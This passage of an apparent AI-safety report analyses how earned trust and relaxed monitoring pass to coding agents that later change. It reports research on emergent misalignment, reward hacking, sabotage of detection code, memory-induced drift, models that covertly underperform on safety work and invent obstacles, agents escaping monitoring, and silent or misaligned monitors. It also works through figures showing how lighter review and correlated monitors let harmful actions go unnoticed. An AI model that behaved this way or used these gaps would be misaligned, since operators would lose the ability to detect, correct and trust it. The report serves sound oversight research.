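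The vehicle itself stayed the same in this example, and software updates are left to future work, so nobody should apply the ratio of 120 to 1,000 to a coding agent. But the leveling off probably applies to coding agents too. No record from before the change, however long, can remove the doubt about whether the change made things worse.

### Pooling evidence from other agents

The company would have to observe about 300 harmless updates to bring the bound on the rate of bad updates down to 1%. At six updates every half-year, that would take 25 years, so it has to look at other agents' updates as well.

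To combine such evidence, statisticians can treat each system's failure rate as a draw from a common distribution, estimate that distribution from existing systems and apply it to the new one. Littlewood and colleagues describe this standard method, which works if the systems are alike, as with nominally identical machines in identical surroundings. Similarity is hard to demonstrate for software, and Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that there was no convincing way even to measure it.

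Pooling reports on updates to AI agents makes sense when developers produced and tested the updates in similar ways, the agents do comparable work, and their operators would have been about equally likely to notice harm. The pool must also include updates that went badly, because adding more reports won't help if companies share only their successes.

The updates also have to be separate trials. If fifty companies install the same new model, they have tested one update fifty times. Together they are much more likely than one company alone to notice if that update was bad, but they have learned little about the next one. The changes each company makes to its own agent's instructions and tools are closer to separate trials.

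### Trust scores

Like the AWS design, the protocol in *SAFEFLOW* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) promotes agents by a score. Each agent has a trust level, which determines what information it may see and act on. The score comes from a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible rate of good behavior is. Two numbers, α and β, set the curve's shape, and both start at 1, which makes every rate equally plausible. An operation without a violation adds to α, a violation adds to β, and the score is the distribution's mean, α/(α + β). If the score exceeds a threshold, such as 0.98, an AI verifier can raise the agent's trust level.

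If every operation has a weight of 1, n clean operations give a score of (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule again. After 48 clean operations the score equals the threshold of 0.98, and the 49th raises it above the threshold. SAFEFLOW gives more weight to operations on more sensitive information, so the number needed for promotion depends on the weights. If every operation had a weight of one half, promotion would take 97 clean operations.

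Forty-nine clean operations are weak evidence for promotion. They are compatible with a violation rate of almost 6%, by the same reasoning as the rule of three, and the average doesn't show this uncertainty. A stricter rule would promote the agent only when there is a 95% probability that its true rate of good behavior is above 0.98, which takes 148 clean operations. *LiSA* (2026), a system that learns rules for judging whether requests are safe, similarly scores its broad rules by the low end of the estimated range. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (2026) finds that a controller with near-perfect landings in trials may not qualify for approval, because there were too few trials.

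SAFEFLOW's score normally covers only the latest 100 operations, so it responds much faster when an agent's behavior changes. If the coding agent's score included all 26,000 clean actions, reviewers would have to detect 530 violations before it fell below 0.98, compared with two for a window of 100. Li and colleagues also lower an agent's trust level as soon as the system detects a violation, without waiting for the score to fall.

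The disadvantage is that 100 clean operations can't support a bound much below 3%, however long the agent has behaved well. Gradual discounting has the same limit. If each action counts 1% less than the one after it, the whole history never counts for more than 100 recent actions. To make the score react quickly to a change, an operator has to give up most of what a long record could show about an unchanged agent.

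A short window also helps only if someone examines the recent operations. If the system counts unexamined operations as clean, an agent that becomes misaligned can keep a high score because nobody has checked its recent work.

### The record after monitoring is relaxed

At a review rate of 5%, the company's reviewers examine 50 actions a week instead of 1,000, so the record grows twenty times more slowly. Doubling a record that took 26 weeks to build would then take ten years.

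This matters little while the agent stays the same, because the company already has a long record of it. It matters much more for versions the company installs after relaxing its monitoring. If each lasts as long as the earlier ones did, reviewers will examine only about 190 of its actions before the next version replaces it. Even if they find nothing wrong, the upper bound on the share of that version's actions that are harmful is about 3.2%, or 32 actions a week. For each version that worked under full review, the bound was 0.16%, or fewer than two actions a week.

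## How a well-behaved agent can later become misaligned

The company in the running example can count its agent's updates because it installed them. But an agent can also change because of something in its memory, a file that another agent wrote, or a new kind of task. These causes differ in how quickly they change the agent and in whether anyone at the company could notice in time to restore closer monitoring.

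### New training

Training changes a model's weights, so it can alter an agent's behavior on every task at once, even if the training doesn't concern the model's values. The company would receive the retrained model as an update and could install it in minutes.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a coding request with insecure code without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code. On eight questions they had selected, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AIs should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o never did. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. In the version published in *Nature* in January 2026, they reported a rate of around 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

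In a control experiment, the researchers trained another copy of the model on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user wanted it for a computer security class. That model stayed well behaved. The misalignment therefore seems to come from what the examples imply about the assistant, which in the original data deceives its users.

Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025) came closer to how developers train models. Reward hacking means getting a high score in training without doing the task as intended, for instance by rigging the tests that grade a program. The researchers gave a model documents describing such tricks, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to them. Once the model had learned to cheat, it did worse on every misalignment test, although nobody had trained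 it in the behavior those tests measured. When asked to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

Anthropic then gave the model ordinary safety training using chat-style conversations. The model behaved well in chats afterwards but stayed misaligned in agentic tasks, so an operator who tested the updated model by chatting with it would have found nothing wrong. Telling the model during training that the cheating was acceptable worked better. It kept cheating, but its misaligned behavior elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. This agrees with the security-class experiment, where the same acts led to misaligned behavior elsewhere only if they implied that the model was doing something wrong.

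Neither team showed that an ordinary update had made a model hostile. Few companies would train an agent on thousands of examples of nothing but concealed flaws, and Anthropic's researchers had supplied the tricks themselves. But models do learn to cheat in normal training, so the starting point is realistic. In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic calls this kind of generalization an especially likely source of misalignment at current capability levels, though its checks on the model's training gave some evidence against it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, argues that the company's newest models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both widespread and unknown. It considers it only "somewhat unlikely" that the training processes themselves could have produced such misalignment.

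### Changed instructions and silent updates

New instructions can change an agent's behavior in seconds, even if its weights stay the same. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok, which replies to posts on X from its own account, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself MechaHitler. In its public apology, xAI said the cause was an update to the software around the underlying language model, not the model itself. The update had brought old instructions back into use. They were active for about 16 hours and told Grok, among other things, not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering.

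Grok kept its name, account and permission to post throughout its 16 hours of misbehavior. People noticed quickly because the posts were public. The public can't see what a coding agent does inside a company, and if reviewers examined 5% of its actions, they would miss most of what it did during a similar period.

OpenAI's April 25, 2025 update to GPT-4o changed the model's weights but not its name, so the change was silent for people using it in ChatGPT. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

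Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and users in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed this, and it released the update. A promotion rule based on how often people accept an agent's proposals would also miss sycophancy, because an agent that has learned to please its reviewers would score better than before.

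An operator can see changes to its own instructions if it keeps a log of them. It may not be able to see a provider's changes to the model, especially if it connects through a name that always points to the latest version. The operator can then detect those changes only through the agent's behavior, and only if it monitors enough of that behavior.

### Accumulated memory and context

An agent's context is the text the model works from, including its instructions, the files it has read and the results of its earlier actions. Its memory is text it keeps from one session to the next. Both grow through ordinary use, so the agent can change even if nobody updates it.

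*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) measured goal drift within single work sessions. The researchers gave coding agents a standing instruction that favored one value over another, such as speed over security, followed by 12 coding requests in random order. In some sessions, the code contained comments in favor of the opposite value, ranging from a friendly tip to a notice about legal compliance. After each request, software checked whether the agent had followed the standing instruction.

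An agent running on GPT-5 mini and instructed to favor speed drifted most clearly. Under pressure from the comments, it followed the instruction at first, but by the ninth request it was violating it in all ten sessions. Agents on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 hardly drifted on the same task. On the other two pairs of values, Haiku did drift, abandoning instructions that went against privacy or security. Grok Code Fast 1 instead drifted away from privacy, exporting user records without anonymizing them although its instructions forbade this.

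Most of the drift was toward values that developers usually want their models to have, and some operators would welcome it. But the agents stopped following an explicit instruction they had followed earlier in the same session, so a check of the first few actions would have been misleading. The experiment doesn't cleanly separate the effect of session length from the effect of pressure from the comments, because the agents encountered more comments as they went on. Violations also rose over time in some sessions without comments, but a second check found no sign that the agents had chosen to disobey. They may have lost track of the instruction. The codebases were small, and Saebo and colleagues admit that the forced choices were somewhat contrived.

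Memory can have a similar effect across sessions. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested whether facts about a user's private life change how an agent does unrelated professional work. In one scenario, the memory records that the user skims novels. The agent then has to merge a large product catalog, and it chooses a quick validation of the data when it should have chosen a thorough one. Dabas and colleagues built 105 such scenarios and compared biased memories with neutral ones, such as mundane facts of the same length. Across eight models, 38% to 83% of critical settings shifted in the harmful direction with biased memories, compared with 5% to 12% with neutral ones. In some scenarios, the harmful shift removed an approval step, so the memory also reduced oversight.

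These rates are for worst cases, because the researchers had an AI rewrite each scenario several times to produce as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2. Some memories also shared words with the settings they affected. When the researchers swapped memories between scenarios to remove the shared words, 85% of the effect remained in Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% in GPT-5.4. The weakness also exists in real tools. An automated scan of 6,062 publicly available tools flagged 10% as having the vulnerable kind of setting, and the researchers induced drift in 42 of the 50 flagged tools they tried, compared with 3 of 50 unflagged tools.

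The experiment added the memories all at once, so it doesn't show how long an agent would take to collect them in normal use. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) gives figures for gradual change, including a median of 73 interactions before drift becomes detectable. But these figures come from 847 simulated workflows and follow from Rath's assumptions about agents, so operators shouldn't plan around them.

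Context can therefore change an agent within an hour, and a new memory can change it from the next session on. Both are text, so the operator can in principle read them, but a reviewer who saw a memory saying that the user skims novels would have no reason to object. Dabas and colleagues also found that memory software often stores a preference as a general rule, without the personal setting it came from, so the agent lacks the information it needs to recognize when the preference doesn't apply.

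### A new situation

An agent may also behave badly without any change to its weights, instructions or memory, because it meets a situation that brings out a disposition nobody had seen. If such situations are rare, the agent's previous record provides little evidence about how it will act in them. If one comes up on average once in 50,000 consequential actions, the running example's agent had about a 59% chance of not meeting it in its 26,000 reviewed actions. At 1,000 actions a week, the company should then expect it about once a year.

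Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four test runs in which a Claude model broke into the systems of real organizations. Anthropic was testing the models' hacking skills in exercises that an outside partner had built. The models' instructions said that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the partner's faulty setup connected them to the open internet. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts from its tests and training and found no other case as serious.

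The incidents were also hard to find. Anthropic's first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts, missed one from January 2026, and the company didn't discover it until August. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that the model had accidentally made its task impossible and tried to quit eight times, but couldn't because of the software. It then attacked a stranger's machine, apparently believing this was part of the exercise. The model considered that the machine might belong to somebody else in only 1% of its reasoning passages.

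Developers can look for rare dispositions before an agent meets the situations that trigger them in real work. Anthropic's alignment researchers do this by searching for setups in which a model fails. They advise caution in estimating how often the failures would occur, since they tailored many of the setups to particular models. Such a search also can't cover every situation. The Mythos report relied partly on data from real use inside the company, and Anthropic saw the remaining risk in changes to how people use the model, such as heavy use of internal software that hadn't existed during the assessment. An operator who raises an agent's autonomy level makes a change of this kind, because the agent can then encounter situations it never met while it was earning trust.

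### Was such an agent ever aligned?

One could object that an agent of this kind was misaligned all along, so it doesn't belong among later-misaligned agents. On this view, it was disposed from the start to misbehave in the rare situation, just as a glass is fragile before anybody drops it, and the clean record didn't reveal this.

If one possible situation is enough to make an agent misaligned, few agents are aligned, because almost any model will behave badly on some input. The word then no longer separates agents that deserve trust from agents that don't. Anthropic's August report avoids this problem by defining misalignment more narrowly. In the definition that thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the word applies to a single piece of a model's processing in a particular situation, not to the model as a whole. Under this definition, the same model can be aligned in one task and misaligned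 in the next, and there is no further fact about whether the model was really aligned.

The reason an agent behaved well earlier matters most for decisions about monitoring. A pretender behaved well because doing so served its bad aims. In an agent with a dormant disposition, the bad aims played no part and the good behavior was as genuine as a steady agent's, so it seems right to count it with the later-misaligned agents. However, unlike an aim that a later update or memory introduces, a dormant disposition could show up in a test before promotion if the testers recreated the situation that triggers it.

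### Spread between instances

Developers and operators usually run many copies, or *instances*, of the same model at once. If one of them becomes misaligned, it could pass the change on. Alex Mallen makes the case for taking this seriously in the Redwood Research essay on risk reports. The argument has five premises:

1. A model with mostly benign motivations may adopt misaligned aims in some rare contexts, for example when it gets an unusually ambitious task in the real world.
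2. Tests before release can easily miss this. The model doesn't have to hide anything from the testers, because the context that triggers the change doesn't come up.
3. Ambitious long-term aims tend to propagate. An instance that has one can achieve more if other instances work toward it too.
4. Instances have ways to influence each other, including shared code, memory files, instructions and public posts.
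5. Models are getting better at long-term planning and stealth, and developers are giving them more memory and access to more of each other's work.

Mallen concludes that, without better safeguards, companies will soon be unable to argue convincingly that their models won't become consistently hostile during use. A model could become hostile this way at a lower level of capability than it would need to fake good behavior during testing, because faking requires it to deceive its testers repeatedly.

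The evidence for these premises is uneven. The incidents in Anthropic's hacking exercises support the claim that rare contexts can bring out behavior that ordinary testing misses, although the models in them weren't pursuing ambitious aims. The experiments on memory and code comments show that text left in an agent's surroundings can change what it does. The claim that ambitious aims propagate is theoretical, and nobody has yet reported an agent recruiting other instances to a long-term aim of its own. Mallen cites Grok's MechaHitler episode as an example of a trait spreading during use, but xAI attributed it to instructions that made Grok imitate the posts around it. That explanation supports the premise about channels, but not the premise that the aims themselves drive the spread.

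Earlier models ran for months without this kind of misalignment. Mallen thinks this is a reason to expect the same of a slightly better model in a similar setting only if the earlier deployments are representative, and greater capability makes them less so. A clean record is weaker evidence after an update for the same reason. Mallen also doubts that early, clumsy attempts would warn people, since a misaligned instance that sees no good opportunity might not try.

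Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 already had a section on this problem, although the essay says the Mythos report is the only company report to discuss it for a particular model. In the Mythos report, Anthropic argues that misalignment is unlikely to spread far between instances unnoticed. Instances communicate mainly through text, such as code and internal messages, and automated monitors or employees see much of it. If a large piece of unusual information reached hundreds of instances over a few days, at least one person would probably come across it. The first attempts to spread misalignment would probably fail or produce misbehavior that is easy to detect. Anthropic accepts that what agents write to each other on the open internet is monitored less, but it considered this risk low because few people had access to the model.

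Mallen broadly agrees with that assessment for Mythos. But the argument assumes that the monitoring stays in place, so an operator who has relaxed oversight can't simply apply it. Suppose a misaligned instance of the company's coding agent leaves traces in 100 separate actions, each with the usual 5% chance of being reviewed and, if reviewed, 50% chance of being recognized. Reviewers have about a 92% chance of recognizing at least one. If the instance leaves only ten traces, the chance is 22%, compared with 99.9% under full review. Lighter monitoring still catches misalignment that has spread widely, but will usually miss it when it is just beginning to spread.

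Anthropic's August report replaced the earlier structure with a chain of claims about misalignment in general. According to *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*, the chain for reversible harm is that a misaligned model would probably try more than once, some attempts would happen where monitors can see them, and Anthropic would detect at least one and then fix the problem. thezvi doubts the detection step, pointing out that Anthropic noticed the break-ins during its hacking exercises only after events at OpenAI led it to search old transcripts. The criticism is fair, although the exercises weren't part of the everyday internal use that this chain covers. Anthropic lists as a limitation of the report that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. It rated the overall risk as low, rather than the "very low" that the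 claims alone would have supported, because it had become less certain. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report for the evaluation organization METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they worked only from Anthropic's text and could not check the underlying data.

### Sloppy drift and hostile aims

A skeptic could accept all of these findings and still say they show carelessness. GPT-4o flattered people, Saebo's agents became too cautious about security, and the agents with biased memories picked bad settings. SC Media reports that Anthropic attributed the break-ins to "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". The Mythos report describes a model that sometimes ignores instructions to get around a technical obstacle, usually openly and to finish its task. Anthropic found that the model was dishonest about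 such actions, or tried to make them harder to notice, in fewer than two in a million outputs. Hostile behavior that carries over from one task to another has appeared mainly in models that researchers trained in ways likely to produce it.

The skeptic is mostly right about current agents. Many of these agents weren't misaligned in the sense of pursuing aims their operators would reject, and much of the drift would end with the session or when somebody deleted a memory. Mallen concedes that the traits most likely to spread unnoticed between today's models would probably be minor or have effects that are easy to spot.

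The distinction matters because the two kinds of agent would respond differently to lighter monitoring. A sloppy agent makes the same mistakes whether or not anyone is watching, so the 5% of actions that reviewers examine are a fair sample of the rest and will eventually show the problem if it lasts. Local drift may end before reviewers see it. Raising the agent's autonomy level is the larger danger, because an agent that no longer needs approval can delete a database through carelessness as easily as through malice.

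A hostile agent has a reason to behave differently when it is watched, so the actions the operator reviews may look clean while the others get worse. It could also wait for an opportunity, use its permissions to influence other instances, or, if it serves as a monitor, let their harmful actions pass. An operator who reviews only a small share of actions could learn almost nothing about a hostile agent, even if the same rate would be adequate for a sloppy one.

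An agent that isn't misaligned may still create one that is, for example by setting up other agents carelessly, a point thezvi attributes to the researcher Nate Soares. Anthropic considers it possible, though unlikely, that a model working around an obstacle could leave a permanent security hole or start a copy of itself that runs outside monitoring. Either is more likely to last if nobody reviews the action that caused it.

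### Speed and visibility

For most of these routes to misalignment, the operator can see that something has changed, or could find the text that caused the change. But to learn whether the agent's disposition is different, the operator has to test the changed agent separately.

| Route | How fast the agent changes | What the operator can see | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| New training | All at once, when the operator installs the update | That there was an update, but not its effect on the agent's aims | Controlled experiments with strong effects |
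| Changed instructions or silent update | Seconds to hours | Its own changes, if it logs them; a provider's changes perhaps only through behavior | Grok and GPT-4o, both in real use |
| Memory and context | Within a session, or from one session to the next | The stored text, though single entries can look harmless | Experiments that applied pressure or selected worst cases; simulations of slow drift |
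| New situation | At once, when the situation arises | Nothing beforehand; afterwards, only the actions that someone examines | Four break-ins during faulty tests; deliberate searches for failures |
| Spread between instances | Possibly days | Messages, code and memory files, where someone monitors them | Mostly argument, with Grok as a partial precedent |

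## How relaxed monitoring passes to the changed agent

Suppose one of these changes makes the company's coding agent misaligned. The agent still logs in with the same account, reviewers still examine 5% of its actions, and it can still take the same actions without asking for approval. This happens because the company decided to trust the agent as it was before the change, but recorded that decision under a name the changed agent still uses.

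### What trust attaches to

A clean record is evidence about the configuration that produced it, but operators rarely grant permissions to a configuration. They grant them to an account, a credential (such as a password or digital key), a product name, a family of models or a job such as reviewing code. These all outlast any single configuration, which is practical because operators don't have to renew every permission whenever an agent saves a memory.

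The practice comes from managing people, and it suits them better than it suits agents. An employee's account normally stays with one person, whose character doesn't suddenly change. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, adds that broad permissions are tolerable for employees largely because of restraints outside the access system. Employees may hold back from something they are technically able and formally allowed to do, because of professional judgment or because they could lose their jobs. An operator can't assume that an agent will do the same.

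*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes a coding agent that a user authorizes to find out why a test fails. Later in the session, the agent might save a tool's output as a general rule, replace a local test with one that uses the network, or hand the next stage to another agent that releases software. If the permission covers the whole session, the changed agent keeps the original agent's access, even though the user evaluated only the original agent.

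Zhang and Zhang distinguish between an agent's competence, the actions its software makes possible, and the effects the surrounding system permits. An agent's aims can change while all three stay the same, so a permission system that tracked only these properties would not detect that the agent had become misaligned.

The review rate carries over most easily because the company set it at 5% for all actions from one account. An updated agent is therefore reviewed at 5% from its first action, whereas a new agent would start under full review. Reviewers' habits also carry over, since the requests still come from "the coding agent".

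Stored rules that relax approvals, like those Claude Code's users write, stay in effect after the agent changes. *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found in simulated attacks that approvals granted during innocent tasks made later harmful actions more likely to succeed.

An agent's autonomy level can stop matching the evidence for it even if the agent doesn't change. Zhang and Zhang point out that an agent may move from editing and testing code to publishing it while its model and software remain bit-for-bit identical. If the level covers both kinds of work, a record earned by editing and testing lets the agent publish code, where mistakes reach other people and are harder to undo.

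### Successors and subagents

When a provider releases a new model, an operator can often switch an agent to it by changing one line of configuration. The switch replaces all the weights at once but keeps the account, its autonomy level and its stored approvals, so the new model starts with freedom that its predecessor took months to earn.

A successor can have faults its predecessor lacked. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi quotes an OpenAI finding about GPT-6 Astra, one of the company's newer models. Researchers noticed that on safety work, the model added unnecessary steps, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. They then gave it matched coding tasks framed as either AI capabilities work or safety research. It completed about 16% of the hidden grading items under the capabilities framing and about 10% under the safety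 framing. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol hadn't shown this gap. In most of the original sessions, OpenAI's monitors didn't flag the behavior as misalignment.

OpenAI researcher Marcus Williams said there was no evidence that the model was being strategic. A simpler explanation is that it treats such tasks as suspicious and avoids refusing openly. Even so, an operator that had trusted GPT-5.6 Sol with safety work and then switched models would have extended that trust to an agent that did the work worse and didn't disclose this.

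Most upgrades probably improve an agent, and a well-tested successor may deserve more freedom than the model it replaces. In that case, the operator should be able to justify the freedom by pointing to the successor's own tests. But if permissions are attached to an account, the successor keeps them by default, even if nobody has looked at those tests.

Agents also pass permissions to *subagents*, which are agents they start to handle part of a task. A subagent always has its own instructions and may run on a different model, so from the start its configuration differs from its parent's. Zhang and Zhang argue that a parent's past success shows that it uses its authority competently, but not that its descendants should inherit that authority. They recommend giving a subagent less authority than its parent and limiting it to the delegated task.

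Monitoring doesn't always pass from one agent to another along with permissions. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that OpenAI has seen several cases in which an agent stayed monitored but new deployments it launched were not. In such cases, an operator that records only the parent agent's review rate would have the wrong figure for much of the work done on its behalf.

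### Valid evidence that no longer applies

When an agent changes, its old record remains true. The company's reviewers really did examine 26,000 actions and find nothing harmful, and no later update can falsify that. Shajari therefore separates two properties of evidence. Evidence is *valid* if it is authentic and hasn't expired, and it is *applicable* if the agent and its circumstances still meet the conditions under which it counts. In Shajari's notation, a piece of evidence e can support trust at time t only if

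Valid(e, t) and Applicable(e, X_t)

both hold, where X_t is the state of the agent and its surroundings at that time.

In Shajari's example, someone evaluates an agent with version 17 of its harness, the software around the model, and the agent then evolves to version 18. The evaluation report is still genuine and in date, so it would pass a check of its signature and expiry date. But if the evaluation depended on something that version 18 changed, the report no longer applies. A report whose stated scope covers that kind of change could still apply.

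Evidence can also stop applying even if the agent stays the same. An evaluation of a trading agent in calm markets is weak evidence of how it will trade in a crash. Shajari's system would respond by restricting the agent, for instance by lowering its limits or requiring human approval, which would not imply that anything is wrong with the agent.

Reducing an agent's authority doesn't automatically stop actions that are already under way. To deal with these, Shajari numbers the successive states of an agent's authority and calls the numbers *authority epochs*. Suppose the system authorizes an order in epoch 41 and queues it. Before the order goes out, new evidence leads the system to cut the agent's trading limit, which starts epoch 42. A checkpoint just before execution compares the two numbers and rejects the order. The agent can ask again, but the system will judge the new request under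 the lower limit.

The epoch number changes only when the agent's authority changes. If the harness moves from version 17 to version 18 and the system finds no reason to reduce the agent's authority, the epoch stays at 41 and queued orders go through. The scheme therefore protects against an agent that later becomes misaligned only if a person or program detects the change and identifies which evidence it undermines. Shajari uses a declared map of dependencies for this and leaves detecting unknown changes as an open research problem.

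That map is hard to draw for an agent with memory. Under a strict reading of applicability, the whole record would become useless every time the agent saved a note. A looser reading would let the operator keep relying on the record even after a line of text had changed the agent's behavior, as happened with Grok's old instructions. A sensible operator would probably treat the record as inapplicable after any change of model and treat most single memories as harmless, though the experiments on memory suggest that some would matter.

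Shajari tested the design only in one simulated trading domain, using scenarios written for the purpose. The prototype reduced and restored authority as evidence changed, ignored changes that didn't matter and rejected outdated orders before they reached a simulated broker. This shows that the system can track and update an agent's authority, but the tests didn't cover whether it would detect a change in the agent's aims, and Shajari doesn't claim that it would.

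### When the monitor changes

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers typically use one frontier AI agent to monitor another. People trust a monitor mostly because of its role. They act on its alarms and relax when it raises none, whichever model is filling that role at the time.

A misaligned monitor can cause harm just by reporting nothing, whereas a misaligned coding agent has to take some harmful action, which leaves a trace somebody might find. From outside, the monitor's lack of reports looks the same as that of a sound monitor watching ten well-behaved agents.

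Suppose the company now runs ten coding agents, each taking 1,000 consequential actions a week. One AI monitor examines all 10,000 actions and clears each one or raises an alarm. It recognizes 80% of harmful actions. People follow up every alarm and also examine a random 5% of the cleared actions, about 500 a week. As before, they recognize half of the harmful actions they examine. A harmful action that the monitor clears therefore has a 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5% chance of being caught.

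The table gives weekly averages for a case in which each misaligned agent takes ten harmful actions a week and a misaligned monitor clears every action it reviews.

| Situation | Harmful actions | Found by the monitor | Found by people | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent misaligned, monitor sound | 10 | 8 | 0.05 | 1.95 |
| One agent and the monitor misaligned | 10 | 0 | 0.25 | 9.75 |
| All ten agents and the monitor misaligned | 100 | 0 | 2.5 | 97.5 |

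With a sound monitor, the company would almost certainly learn of the misaligned agent in the first week. Once the monitor has changed too, the overall catch rate falls from 80.5% to 2.5%, and people have about a 22% chance each week of finding even one of the ten harmful actions. The rate falls for all ten agents, so although the other nine may still be reliable, people will probably not notice if one of them deletes the wrong database by mistake.

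When people do find a harmful action that the monitor missed, they may misread it. A sound monitor also misses two of the ten harmful actions, and people would find one of its misses about every 20 weeks, compared with about every four weeks for the changed monitor. A single miss is therefore some evidence that the monitor has changed, but the company could easily attribute it to the monitor's known 20% miss rate.

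Much depends on which reports people read. If they read only those that raise an alarm, where the problems seem to be, they would find nothing, because the changed monitor raises no alarms.

A company can end up worse off than if it had never had a monitor, because companies usually appoint one so that they can relax something else. If people at this company used to examine every action and recognized half of the harmful ones, the monitor raised the catch rate from 50% to 80.5%. When the monitor changed, the rate fell to 2.5% because the people had moved on to other work. If the monitor was simply added to existing checks, the company ends up no worse off, since people would have found 2.5% of harmful actions in any case.

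### Shared weights and shared mistakes

The outcome in the bottom row of the table is much more likely if all eleven agents run on the same model and receive the same update than if they change independently, which would make it very unlikely.

Suppose an update has a 2% chance (an invented figure) of making a model misaligned. If the coding agents and the monitor use different models, and the two updates are independent, the chance that both become misaligned is 0.02 × 0.02, or 1 in 2,500. If they share a model, the chance is 1 in 50. Sharing a model does lower the chance of any misalignment, from nearly 4% to 2%. But if the shared model becomes misaligned, the company loses its monitor just when its coding agents need monitoring.

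This assumes that a bad update affects the model in both jobs. It might not, since a monitor has different instructions and sees different material. But a change could also reach the monitor through what the other agents write, which it has to read.

Humans reviewing a small sample of actions would probably notice a change this widespread within a week, as they would with misalignment that had spread between many instances. By then, most of the harmful actions would already have taken effect.

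Monitors can also make the same mistakes as the agents they watch, even when neither is misaligned. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. In a larger set of 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with an expected 13%. Sharing a developer raised agreement in that set by about seven percentage points and sharing an architecture by about eight, so most of the overlap also occurred between unrelated models. More accurate models overlapped more, even after the researchers accounted for those similarities.

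Kim and colleagues then used some of the models as judges of the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, often by more when they came from the same provider. This happens because a judge that would have given the same wrong answer marks it correct. This is one way *self-preference*, a judge's tendency to favor its own output, can extend to a whole family of models. A monitor with the same weakness would approve a careless database change because it would have made the same one.

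Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports a test that is closer to harmful actions than multiple-choice questions are. AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra monitor records of GPT-6 Astra in a simulated security setting. The monitor failed to flag 19% of the records that contained a violation, and it missed more when it could also read the other model's full reasoning. AISI warned that models from one family may have similar blind spots, but it is unclear how much of the 19% this explains. OpenAI had temporarily restricted AISI to OpenAI's models for the part that used full reasoning, and AISI said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

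Adding more monitors, the obvious response, helps less when their errors are correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured this effect for voting AI judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. Among ten judges, the average correlation between the errors of any two was 0.21, and together they carried about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The standard formula for n equally correlated judges, n / (1 + (n − 1) × 0.21), gives the same result. It also implies that at this correlation, no number of judges can carry more information than about 4.8 independent ones. The dependence was stronger among the accurate frontier judges, including those from different providers.

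In the running example, two independent monitors that each miss 20% of harmful actions would both miss 4%. With a correlation of 0.21, they would both miss 0.04 + 0.21 × 0.2 × 0.8, or about 7.4%. A second monitor is still well worth having because it reduces misses by almost two-thirds, though a company that assumed independence would have expected a cut of four-fifths.

Even a different kind of judge may not make independent errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialized decision models at grading work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, and the errors stayed correlated when the researchers used each vendor's higher tier. The study covered only two decision models and couldn't isolate the cause of the correlation. Some of the "errors" may reflect unstated conventions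 or disagreement among the human graders, so the judges may share fewer real mistakes than the figures suggest.

### Choosing a monitor

An operator could appoint a monitor because it has a good record, because it cannot do much harm, or because somebody else keeps checking it. When the monitor changes, some of these reasons remain much stronger than others.

A good record is the weakest of them. If 10 of the week's 10,000 actions are harmful, a monitor that clears everything is right 99.9% of the time. The monitor should be judged on how it handled actions that someone else knew to be harmful, and ordinary work may include very few of these. A record as a coding agent is even less relevant, because monitoring is a different job. GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that a model can work normally on most tasks but do worse on safety tasks, which include monitoring.

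An operator can supplement the record by testing whether the model would abuse the job. In *Gram* (2026), Google DeepMind put Gemini models through 17 simulated jobs that gave them an incentive to commit sabotage, and the models misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs. Many of these cases came from overeagerness, such as getting carried away with a role or pursuing a goal too hard. Results like these are better evidence than a record with no incidents, because the tests gave the models an opportunity and a reason to misbehave. Google's October 2026 safety report on a newer model, Gemini 4 Argon, also includes an assessment of its models' alignment, according to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*.

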